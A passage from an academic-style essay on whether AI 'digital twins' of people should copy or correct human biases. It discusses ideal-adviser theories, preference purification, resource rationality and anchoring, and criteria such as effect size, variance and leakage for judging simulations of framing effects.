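Philosophers have raised serious objections to ideal-adviser theories. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), points out that to judge which life would be best for someone, an adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside. But knowing some lives this way rules out knowing others. A person who has lived a worldly life can't also know what it is like to grow up Amish and never to have known anything else. Giving her amnesia between lives doesn't obviously help, because she would eventually have to remember them all together to compare them. Sobel also worries that a perfected adviser might see an ordinary human life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

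In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that what people make of a fact depends on their temperament and what they already care about. An adviser able to appreciate every possible life vividly would need a very different temperament from Denise's. The adviser might be wise, but it isn't clear why Denise should want what someone so different from her wants for her.

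These objections apply to full information, which a theory needs if it is to define a person's good in every case. A twin choosing an energy tariff needs only a price list, and Ruth's needs only one fact about ventilators, which a nurse could have told her in a minute without changing who she was. People don't need full information to idealise. *On the limits of idealized values* lists, as one attraction of idealising, that people already do it when they ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't blinded by some bias.

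The objections get stronger as the corrections get larger, and Yudkowsky's notion of distance suggests where to stop. A builder could allow only corrections that the twin can explain in terms the person already accepts. The twin could then tell Denise that she can get the same gas for £180 less, but not advise her to leave her husband on the basis of ten thousand simulated years of reflection. Some choices, such as having a child or joining a religion, might change what she cares about. In those cases a better-informed Denise may have no single answer, and the twin would do better to set out what it has found and leave the choice to her.

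### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues attack a different assumption. They argue that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell's faults make people lose information, miscalculate and give in to temptation, so removing it should reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But rational choice needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational choice does, and they find no account in this literature of psychological processes that would produce such an agent.

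In their example, Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more pleasure the cake would give. If Joe's values don't determine how to weigh health against pleasure, SuperReasoner may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference to uncover.

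The same argument counts against operating on the patient who wanted a 90% chance. The survey told her the odds, and if the doctor had asked her what they were, she would have said 90%. Choosing as if the figure were lower doesn't show that she believed it was, or that she was trying to calculate an expected utility and got it wrong. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor adjust her answers to fit a model he finds useful, which they call regularisation, as long as he doesn't claim to have found out what she really wanted. Without that claim, he has a much weaker justification for operating on someone who would have said no.

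This criticism does not apply to Denise's tariff. Infante and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which suppliers sell identical energy at different prices, and accept that one can reasonably call overpaying a mistake. Price gives a ranking of the tariffs that does not depend on how anyone sees them. There is no comparable ranking of mugs against money, or of cake against fruit.

Defenders of purification can do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases the practice on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes are consistent with one another, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. Consistency is then a standard that others can apply to Joe without supposing that anything inside him already meets it. (Hausman never fully endorsed the approach that Infante and colleagues describe, as Infante, Lecouteux and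 Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*.)

This answers the psychological complaint but not the practical one. A consistent student would value the mug at one price, but consistency doesn't determine whether that price should be $7.12, $3.12 or something in between. Economists who want a single answer have to get it from somewhere other than her choices. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. When a consumer's choices change with the context, a measure of welfare can't both use preferences that stay the same across contexts and defer to her own choices. The paper sorts existing approaches by which of these two requirements they keep.

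A builder could at least use a faithful twin to find out when this problem arises. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Suppose Denise's twin orders her groceries. The builder could give it all the nutritional facts and then simulate her choices after lunch and before dinner, with the fruit listed first and with the cake listed first. Every simulated version of her would presumably pick the cheaper energy tariff, so the twin could choose it for her. But if her choice of snack changes with the time of day, she has no settled preference for the twin to act on, and it should ask her.

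The check is useless with a hyper-rational twin, because the twin would give the same answer at every hour and in every order. Denise would appear to have a firm preference when she doesn't.

### Who chooses the corrections

By default, the builder decides what counts as a mistake. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, shows how many decisions go into even a simple predictor of patients' wishes. Its designers must choose which information to include and how much weight to give each piece, and more than one model may be reasonable. The builder of an improved twin must also decide what to correct. One careful team might treat Ruth's fear of needles as an error while another treats it as part of her, and their twins would give her doctors opposite advice.

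Ruth is the obvious person to settle this, while she still can. Earp and colleagues want P4 use to be voluntary wherever possible, with patients saying in advance what data it may use and how its predictions should rank against their relatives' views. They also take up a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for someone who still has capacity to check and edit. The draft could also list proposed corrections. Ruth might read that her doctors would give her a drip if she were unconscious, despite her fear, and either agree or cross it out. Her agreement would be worth far more than a prediction that a better-informed Ruth would have agreed.

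It also matters whether the twin advises or acts. Denise can ignore an adviser that is wrong about what she would disown, but she would learn of a delegate's mistake only after it had acted. She might therefore let her twin switch tariffs whenever the energy is the same, the price is lower and there is no exit fee, but require it to ask before changing anything else. Earp and colleagues also imagine AI that helps a person develop morally by challenging her values. An adviser can do that openly, and Denise can argue back, but a delegate that acted on the values it had calculated she ought to hold would no longer be acting for her.

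A P4 is formally an adviser, but the patient can't dispute its advice, so other people have to do that for her. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that families and doctors might feel morally, or even legally, bound to follow an accurate P4. Relatives seem to want to keep control of the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of using predictors, but a recurring theme was that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than her preferences. A veto would let Ruth's sister protect her from a bad twin, but also overrule a good one.

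If Denise has to authorize the twin's corrections, the inertia that keeps her on the expensive tariff may also keep her from ever giving it permission to switch. Her supplier or the twin's builder could grant the permission by default and let her opt out, but that would rely on the same inertia the twin is meant to correct, and she might never notice what she had agreed to. It would be better to ask her once, show her both prices, and make the permission easy to withdraw.

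## The case that many biases are not errors

Whether builders want to copy Denise's errors or remove them, they need to know which of her habits are errors. Some researchers object that the usual standards, such as probability theory and expected utility theory, ignore the time and effort that thinking takes. Someone who stops early with a rough answer may do better overall than someone who works out the exact one, and her "bias" may simply result from saving that time and effort.

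### Good enough decisions

The economist Herbert Simon made this objection in the 1950s. To be sure of the best move in chess, a player would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations, which nobody can do. Simon concluded that a theory of rational choice has to start from what the chooser can compute, and called this approach bounded rationality. He suggested that people often "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who is offered seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, she can take it without looking at the other five. One of those might have a higher expected value, but checking them would take time.

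Simon also thought that a good strategy depends on the environment, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built his theory of ecological rationality on that idea. On this theory, people rely on simple rules, or heuristics, that work because they suit the situations people usually face. A heuristic can even be more accurate than a method that uses more information. Suppose a careful method of estimating rents is right on average, but combines so many unreliable pieces of evidence that its estimates have a variance of 25. Its average squared error is then also 25. A crude rule whose estimates are 3 units too low on average, with a variance of only 4, has an average squared error of 3² + 4 = 13. Replacing the crude rule with the careful method to remove the bias would nearly double the average squared error.

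Gigerenzer also argues that experimenters sometimes apply the wrong standard. In the feminist bank teller problem, participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and many rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" alone. Gigerenzer points out that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech, and a participant who takes it that way breaks no rule of probability. Fewer people rank "feminist bank teller" higher when they are asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman had found this themselves, but they still regarded the original answers as mistakes.

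### When to stop thinking

Lieder and Griffiths turn Simon's idea into a definition. Among all the heuristics a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one maximises

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the thinking],

where E means the expected value. The cost includes her time and whatever else she could have done with her attention. She doesn't have to solve this problem herself, which could take more effort than the original decision. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have usually found a good heuristic for her already.

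Anchoring shows how this can produce a bias. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 212°F, the figure at sea level, and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, models this as a series of small, partly random changes to the estimate. The person always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible given what she knows, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't. After enough changes the starting point would no longer matter, but each change takes time, and on average the later ones improve the estimate less.

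Suppose Denise is selling a bicycle to a neighbour who would pay £200. She starts from £160, the price a friend got for a similar one, so she is £40 too low. Each step of further thought, such as remembering another sale, removes 20% of the remaining gap and costs her £2 worth of time. Every pound by which she underprices the bicycle costs her £1. After *t* steps, her total cost in pounds is

40 × 0.8ᵗ + 2*t*.

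| Steps | Remaining gap | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £40.00 | £0 | £40.00 |
| 4 | £16.38 | £8 | £24.38 |
| 7 | £8.39 | £14 | £22.39 |
| 8 | £6.71 | £16 | £22.71 |
| 20 | £0.46 | £40 | £40.46 |

The seventh step gains her £2.10, slightly more than it costs. The eighth would gain only £1.68, so she should stop after seven and ask for £191.61. Her price is still about £8.40 too close to her starting point, which is an anchoring bias, but removing it would cost her more than she would gain. If she took 20 steps, she would do worse than if she had asked for £160 straight away.

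Denise can't work out exactly when to stop, because she would need to know the right price already. In Lieder's model, people instead take a number of steps that works well on average for that kind of question.

The model predicts that people will adjust further from a starting number when the penalty for errors is higher, and less far when the penalty for taking time is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, one in which participants came up with the starting number themselves and one in which the experimenters supplied it. Earlier studies had found that paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring on their own starting numbers but usually not on supplied ones. Lieder's simulations reproduced this difference: with payment, adjustment rose from 66% to 78% of the distance to the right answer for people's own starting numbers, but stayed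 at about 44% for supplied ones. Lieder explains that people knew much less about the quantities in the experiments with supplied numbers, so extra adjustment steps did little to improve their estimates. The model is less convincing for another experiment on payment, where it needed 5 steps without payment and 1,000 with it to fit the results. It is hard to believe that participants actually did this.

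### Copying the limits

If this account is right, a twin built for prediction should reproduce a person's limits, which will then produce the biases. If a builder instead measured Denise's £8.40 error and programmed it into her twin, the twin would mispredict her price when the stakes changed. If she were pricing five identical bicycles, each pound of error would cost her £5. She should take 14 steps, and her price would be only £1.76 too low. If she were in a hurry and each step cost her £4, she should stop after four steps, with a price £16.38 too low. A twin without her limits could still match all three prices, but its builder would probably have to observe her in each situation first.

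Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, make a similar case to engineers whose machines must anticipate what people will do. Psychologists have compiled a long list of biases, each tied to particular situations, and it is hard to tell which will matter in a new one. A model of people's limits can at least make a prediction in a new situation. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) applies this approach to sequence learning, deriving its predictions from a range of memory and computing limits instead of fitting them to participants' answers. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), restricting a language model's resources made it interpret sentences in a more human-like way. These results are encouraging, but they concern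 sequences and sentences rather than the choices of a particular person.

On this account, Denise is right to stop after seven steps because each one costs her £2. If a step costs a twin acting on her behalf only a penny, the same calculation gives 30 steps, which would leave its price about 5p too low. That twin should therefore ask for more than she would, even though she has reasoned well. If the twin only advises her, it has to allow for her limits again. Lieder and Griffiths recommend teaching people simple heuristics that make good use of limited resources, instead of drilling them in logic and probability theory. Denise's twin might tell her to check what three similar bicycles sold for and ask for the middle price.

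Some proposals for AI alignment also use resource rationality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of aligning a system with people who have limited cognitive abilities and possibly inconsistent preferences.

### Do more able people make fewer errors?

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West defended the traditional standards in an influential article in 2000. They had given students many of the classic reasoning problems and compared their answers with measures of cognitive ability, such as scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Students who gave the textbook answer to one problem tended to do so on others, and to have higher scores. It would be odd for the most able students to favour these answers if they were just the experimenters' mistake. By the same reasoning, Stanovich and West saw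 reason to doubt the textbook answers to some problems about base rates (how common something is in general), because more able students were no more likely than others to give them.

This correlation is good evidence against the idea that participants usually understood the questions sensibly and experimenters wrongly marked their answers as errors. It is much weaker evidence against the resource-rational account, which also predicts it. Suppose someone who thinks faster than Denise removes 30% of the remaining gap with each step. She should stop after six steps, when her price is still £4.71 too low. She is more accurate than Denise, even though both stopped at the right time.

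Stanovich and West accepted that it makes little sense to call people irrational for lacking mental capacity. But they found that among equally able students, those more willing to think actively and consider evidence against their own views tended to do better. The others apparently had the capacity and didn't use it. A defender of the resource-rational account could reply that thinking takes more effort for the less willing students. But unless someone can measure that effort separately, defenders could use the same reply to excuse almost any mistake.

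More recent evidence on ability is mixed. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 175 people to make estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. People anchored more strongly when they saw the anchor before the background information than when they saw it afterwards. Remembering the longer number increased this difference, and people with more working memory showed a smaller difference (a correlation of −0.38). This suggests that memory limits matter, but it doesn't show that people use their limited memory well. Stanovich and West themselves reported in 2008 that many classic biases, including anchoring, framing effects and the sunk-cost effect, were unrelated to cognitive ability in their studies. This removes one reason to trust the textbook answer in those cases. But if the biases came from cognitive limits, we would expect more able people to show less of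 them.

### Biases that limits explain badly

The resource-rational account does not explain well why Denise stays on her energy tariff. She already knows about the cheaper one, so she has little left to think about, and switching would take 20 minutes and save her £180 in the first year. Unless her time is worth more than £540 an hour, she would be better off switching. The sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a bad project because of what they have already spent on it, is also hard to explain as a way of saving effort, because ignoring the past spending would take less thought than including it.

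Even anchoring is only partly explained. When someone asks whether a quantity is more or less than a certain number, the number is often a clue, so it can be reasonable to start estimating from it. But in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the number came from a wheel of fortune. Stopping adjustment early might explain why participants' estimates stayed close to that number, but not why they started from it.

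Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their approach is harder to apply to new environments, rare decisions and beliefs with few practical consequences, because evolution and learning have had little opportunity or reason to improve people's heuristics there. Choosing among energy tariffs is new in evolutionary terms, and most people do it too seldom to get much practice. The two psychologists also warn that researchers who postulate cognitive limits carelessly can make irrational behaviour look rational, and they recommend measuring the limits independently. That would be a change for economists. According to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), their models generally take a cognitive limit as given and work out what biases it would produce.

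Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely consistent about what their theory is for. They describe it as a method for building models, not a new standard for judging people, but later they propose redefining "cognitive bias" as a violation of resource rationality. The redefinition would help someone building an improved twin. It would count Denise's failure to switch tariffs as a bias but not her bicycle price, and only the failure to switch is evidence that she reasons badly.

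### Models without human limits

The same ideas may help explain why language models that imitate people often fail to reproduce their biases. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, argue that many human fallacies reflect limited attention, memory and time, whereas a twin answers from patterns in its training text and faces no comparable limits on deliberation. They add that the Linda error tends to persist in twins, perhaps because Linda's description makes "feminist" a typical thing to say next. If so, a twin can give the same wrong answer as a person for a different reason. Zhang and Ma didn't vary the models' resources, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

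Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, develops a similar hypothesis for strategic games, in which the best choice depends on what others do. Teo writes a person's choice and a model's choice as

*y*(human) = *y*(classical) + *δ*
*y*(model) = *y*(classical).

The classical term is the choice that standard game theory prescribes, and *δ* is the systematic difference between that choice and what people choose, which arises because they can't or don't do the full calculation. Textbooks and exam answers contain the solutions to well-known games, so a model can retrieve a solution without the limited reasoning that produces *δ* in people. Teo thinks a prompt that asks for biased choices doesn't recreate those limits, because the model just retrieves examples of people being biased.

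Models trained to reason at length before answering do calculate, but Teo expects their mistakes to follow a different pattern from people's. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects others to choose at random, and so to average 50, picks 33. One who expects everyone to reason that way picks 22, and unlimited reasoning leads to 0. People usually stop after one or two rounds of reasoning, even with plenty of time. How far a reasoning model goes depends on its computing budget and on how much text it can process at once.

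Teo presents no new data but proposes four tests of whether a model's *δ* resembles a person's. Researchers would check whether *δ* varies with features of the game such as the stakes, whether it leans in the direction a known bias predicts, whether earlier rounds affect later choices, and whether it stays the same when the game is reworded. They would also need to try games whose solutions are not in the training data, where Teo expects models to make errors of their own.

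Teo's evidence only partly fits the hypothesis. In one study he cites, models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game than to what people did. But another study found that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. The classical choice is to betray the other player, so the model was further from it than people were, even though game theory textbooks teach it. Teo also includes concern for fairness in *δ*, although, like Denise's gifts to the hospice, it may reflect a person's values rather than a limit on her reasoning.

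Language models have limits too. Wu and colleagues argue mathematically that because models process text in order, they cannot avoid some influence from earlier material, including irrelevant numbers. They measured anchoring in 12 models and list results for six, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with rates between 38% and 51%. These models are now old. Even if some influence is unavoidable, it may be small in newer models, and it may not vary with time pressure and stakes as it does in people.

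## What a simulation of a biased person has to match

Anyone who wants a twin to reproduce a bias has to decide what it should match. It might match people's average answer, the spread of their answers, the effect an experiment has on them, each individual's answer, their response to new wordings and stakes, or the process behind their answers. These criteria are in roughly increasing order of difficulty, and a simulation can do well on several of them and still get the bias wrong.

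In a made-up experiment, a thousand people read about a factory where 100 jobs are at risk. Half of them choose between a plan that saves 40 jobs for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of saving all 100 and a 60% chance of saving none. The others choose between losing 60 jobs for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of losing all 100 and a 40% chance of losing none. Both groups face the same options, described to one as gains and to the other as losses. In the gain group, 70% choose the sure option, compared with only 40% in the loss group. This difference is called a framing effect, and it violates the rule that people's choices shouldn't depend on how the same options are described.

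Four teams, A to D, each build a twin of every participant and show it the version that its person read.

| | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Average | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| A | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| B | 90% | 20% | 55% | 70 points |
| C | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| D, original wording | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
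| D, new wording | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

C matches the percentage of people who choose each option but not which people choose it, as if someone had shuffled the answers within each frame. D matches each person's choice, but only with the original wording. When the researchers reword the problem, people show the same framing effect as before, but D's twins show none.

### Averages and spread

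To compare averages, Peng and colleagues use Glass's Δ, which is

(twins' mean − people's mean) / people's standard deviation.

Δ is zero for A over both frames together, which is good enough for someone who only needs the total. But A's twins show no framing effect. They choose the sure option 15 points too rarely in the gain frame and 15 points too often in the loss frame, and the two errors cancel.

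Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn about errors of this kind. Let *Z* be 1 in the gain frame and 0 in the loss frame, and let *ε* be the twin's answer minus the person's. An estimate of the framing effect from the twins is then off by

Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*) = −0.15 − 0.15 = −0.30,

which is the whole effect. Errors don't have to be large to do damage, as long as they vary with the thing under study. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% accurate and still biased an estimate by about 30%.

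Researchers usually measure spread by dividing the standard deviation of the twins' answers by the standard deviation of people's answers. In a yes-or-no choice, the percentage who say yes determines the spread, but on a rating scale the average rating doesn't. If half a town rates a proposal 1 out of 7 and the other half rates it 7, twins that all answer 4 have the right average but a ratio of zero.

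Twins can vary too little even when their builder has made no mistake. By the law of total variance,

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)],

where *Y* is a person's answer and *X* is the persona prompt. The first term on the right is the variation that the persona prompts can predict. The second is what remains among people with the same persona prompt, including each person's own noise. A twin that always gives its best guess, E[*Y* | *X*], has only the first kind of variation. If persona prompts predict 25% of the variance, the ratio of standard deviations is √0.25 = 0.5, although no other guess would have a smaller average squared error.

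The builder could instead make each twin draw an answer at random from the distribution for people with its persona prompt. The ratio would rise to 1, but the correlation between the twins' answers and people's would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. So one set of answers can't be both the best guesses about individuals and a realistic sample of the population's answers.

Current models seem to behave more like guessers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that models' responses were closer to a transformed version of the expected answer than to draws from the human distribution. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model tended to make its largest errors on the same questions as a predictor that gives everyone the average answer (a correlation of 0.71 across 133 questions). Making a model's output more random doesn't solve this. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports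 a ratio near 0.5 at every randomness setting it tested, and explains that randomness makes each persona's answers more varied, while the missing variation is between personas. Asking the model for a whole distribution of answers made the ratio too high, between 1.26 and 1.37.

### The size of the effect

B has the right average and a framing effect in the right direction. Many studies check only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects by this standard. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model that produces effects everywhere will do well in a study that leaves out those cases.

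B's effect is more than twice as large as it should be, so a researcher who plans her study from B's results will recruit too few people. She needs about 39 people in each frame for an 80% chance of detecting the real effect, but using the same formula with B's results, she would recruit about four. Park and colleagues give this warning about their own twins, which also exaggerated experimental effects.

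Too little spread makes the exaggeration worse when researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For people, *d* is 0.30 / 0.47 = 0.63. For B it is 0.70 / 0.35 = 1.98, about three times as large, because the difference between averages is too big and the twins' answers also vary too little within each frame. Twins with the right difference between averages would still have twice the correct *d* if their standard deviation were half that of people.

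### The individual's own answer

C has the right average and the right effect, which is all a regulator needs to predict how a crowd will respond to a letter. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also want a twin to reproduce a person's opinions, knowledge and "characteristic gaps", including the patterns of bounded rationality that behavioural economists have documented. But they count a twin as close enough if a similar person could have behaved as the twin does and the aggregate figures match. C could pass that test and still be useless to Denise if she wanted a twin to choose for her.

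Peng and colleagues measure how close each twin comes to its own person with

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range).

If Denise answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the deviation is 1, the range is 6 and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. High scores are easy to get. Random answers reached 0.63 in the studies, and if people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75.

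They also calculate the correlation across people for each question, which shows whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people of the same age, sex and politics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. Similarly, when Kinzinger and Hartmann had models reason before answering, the correlation rose but accuracy did not change.

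A correlation across questions for one person is a much easier test. Nearly everyone rates honesty above theft, so a twin that gives the national average for every question will correlate well with almost anybody, even though its correlation across people is zero. The correlation across people can also be slightly misleading if participants read different versions of a question. C's shuffled twins have a correlation of zero within each frame but 0.09 when both frames are pooled, because the twins and the people respond to the same frames.

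### When accuracy counts against fidelity

Suppose that someone chooses option A on 70% of occasions and option B on the rest. A twin that always says A will agree with her 70% of the time. A twin that reproduces her wavering, by choosing A with a probability of 0.7, will agree with her only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. The more lifelike twin gets the lower score.

The same thing happens in the factory experiment. If neither B nor C has any information about individuals, B's twins agree with their people 61% of the time and C's only 55%, even though C has the correct framing effect and B's is far too large. Twins that all took the sure option in the gain frame and all gambled in the loss frame would agree 65% of the time, with a framing effect of 100 points. A team that chose its twins by accuracy alone would therefore choose ones that exaggerate the bias. Similarly, when Park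 and colleagues fine-tuned a model on economic games, it had a smaller average error than any of their prompted twins but gave nearly everyone the same answer.

People's agreement with their own earlier answers is the usual ceiling for a twin's accuracy, but a twin that always gives its best guess can exceed it. The wavering person, who answers A 70% of the time, agrees with herself 58% of the time. A twin that always says A matches her 70% of the time, so it scores 70 / 58, or 121% of the ceiling. The same is true of correlations. In Park and colleagues' study, participants' answers to the survey questions with ordered answers had a correlation of 0.76 with the ones they gave two weeks later. If the differences between the two sets of answers were pure noise, a twin that always gave each person's long-run average would reach a correlation of √0.76 = 0.87.

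A builder can avoid the conflict by asking the twin for a probability instead of a choice. Park and colleagues used the Brier score for 200 participants. It is the squared difference between the stated probability of A and the outcome, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, so lower is better. As with the logarithmic penalty, the expected score is best when the forecast matches the true probability. If a person chooses A 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30.

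### A bias that nobody observes in one person

Denise read the gain version and took the sure option. Her framing bias depends on what she would have chosen if she had read the loss version, but nobody observed that choice. This was a between-subjects experiment, meaning each participant saw only one version, so it measured the difference between groups and not the bias of any individual.

The group results don't even show how many people the frame affects. Let *b* be the share of people who would take the sure option only in the gain frame, and *r* the share who would take it only in the loss frame. The experiment shows that

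*b* − *r* = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

The same two percentages could arise if *b* is 30% and *r* is zero, or if *b* is 60% and *r* is 30%. In the second case, the wording changes the choices of 90% of people, many of them in the unexpected direction.

The researchers could ask Denise to answer both versions, but she might notice that they are the same and make her answers agree. If they wait a month between versions, her answers may differ by chance. Someone who is equally likely to choose either option on any given day will change her answer half the time, whatever the frame. Of the 16 experiments on biases that Zhang and Ma ran on twins, 11 were between-subjects, so those 11 did not measure any individual's bias that could be compared with the twin's.

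A twin can answer both versions without remembering the other, so its builder can see whether it switches. To check this against people, the builder has to compare groups again. If the twins correctly predict who switches, the human framing effect should be concentrated among the people whose twins switch. With C's shuffled twins, the effect would be 30 points both among those people and among everyone else.

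### New wordings and leakage

D passes every test so far, as long as the researchers use the original wording. If they published the factory problem years ago, the model's training data may include both the problem and its results. Its match with people would then be due to leakage, and would be weak evidence of how it handles new problems. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage in their own twins, which showed a strong default effect in a classic published task but none in a new one.

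Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. They made small changes to the wording that greatly changed the meaning, and had 374 people rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). In one scenario, a man cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the researchers changed to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

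The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the old wordings, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new ones. The rewording shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. Centaur's ratings shifted the most of the four. Its developers had trained it on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but it did little better than the model it was built on. All four models are now old, and some of the new scenarios are so strange (one involves closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito) that people may not have known what to make of them. The result is a good reason to test new wordings, but it is weak evidence about how today's models would do.

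Hullman and colleagues hold that test results generalise only if there is no leakage. If a model has trained on the tested scenarios but not on the ones a researcher cares about, its score will overstate how well it predicts the latter. Yet only one of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed tested models' predictions on new scenarios. To guard against leakage, researchers can use a model whose training data is public, or test a model on experiments conducted after its training ended.

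Researchers can also define the full set of problems in advance. For example, combining five different job totals, eight sets of odds and five wordings gives 200 versions of the factory problem. If the researchers test people on a random 40, the twins' score on those 40 is a fair estimate of their score on all 200, even if the model has memorised a few. The estimate doesn't apply to problems outside the 200.

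Another test is to change the stakes. A twin that has learned only the usual size of a bias will miss any resulting change in it, as it would with the price of Denise's bicycle.

### Whether matching answers is enough

Even if D's successor matched people on all 200 versions, some researchers would still want to know how it arrives at its answers. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Zhang and Ma apply two parts of the idea to twins. Construct representation concerns the processes that produce the answers, and nomothetic span is about how scores relate to other measures. For example, if people who are good with numbers are less swayed by frames, their twins should be too.

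Zhang and Ma also explain how a twin could reproduce an effect for the wrong reason. If a prompt describes someone as 65 years old, the model may also answer as if she were retired and in poorer health. In the factory problem, the word "losing" might lead a model to answer as if there were a recession, in which the sure plan looks less safe. The resulting 30-point effect would match people's, but it wouldn't be a framing effect, because the model would be responding to two different situations.

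*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found a mismatch of this sort. Five models broadly reproduced some patterns in people's moral judgements of someone who discloses information. But they judged the disclosure kinder and less hostile than people did, and in four of the five, judgements of character depended less than people's on whether the motive seemed competitive. A study that recorded only the final judgements would have missed these differences.

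*LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) traces the disagreement to a dispute in the philosophy of science. Reliabilists hold that a good record of matching the data can justify relying on a simulation, even if nobody understands how it works. Their opponents reply that a flawed procedure can produce correct results, so the justification has to refer to the procedure as well. Flórez Sánchez thinks both sides have encouraged useful work, reliabilists on better prompts and training, and their opponents on methods for examining what happens inside a model.

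The reliabilists are right when a regulator tests one more letter like the forty she has already tested on people. The record is then good evidence, and the process makes no practical difference. Their opponents have the better case when the question is new, because a shared process would be a reason to expect the match to continue. The two sides are closer than they seem, because varying the wording and the stakes also tests the process from outside. A twin that gives the right answers by the wrong process should eventually stop matching the person, as D's did.

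Schröder and colleagues relay a more practical objection, that if researchers have to check the twins against people for every new question, they could just use the people's answers. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers can combine both sets of answers. Suppose 90% of B's twins take the sure option in the gain frame, and the researchers also have answers from 100 of the people. Of those 100 people, 70% take the sure option, while 90% of their own twins do. The researchers subtract this 20-point difference from the twins' overall figure and estimate that 70% of all the people would take the sure option.

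This correction removes the bias, but it gives a more precise estimate than the 100 human answers alone only if the twins predict individuals fairly well. With C's shuffled twins, the difference between a twin's answer and its person's answer has a variance of 0.42, twice that of the human answers, so this simple correction would make the estimate less precise. Even a researcher who cares only about averages therefore has a reason to want each twin to match its own person.

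### Too human to model

So far, a closer match has been an improvement. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, argue that for some purposes lifelike detail is a drawback. Scientists often build a model to explain something, and for this they leave out most of reality on purpose. One example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads:

*f*(*t*) = [*p* + *qF*(*t*)] × [1 − *F*(*t*)].

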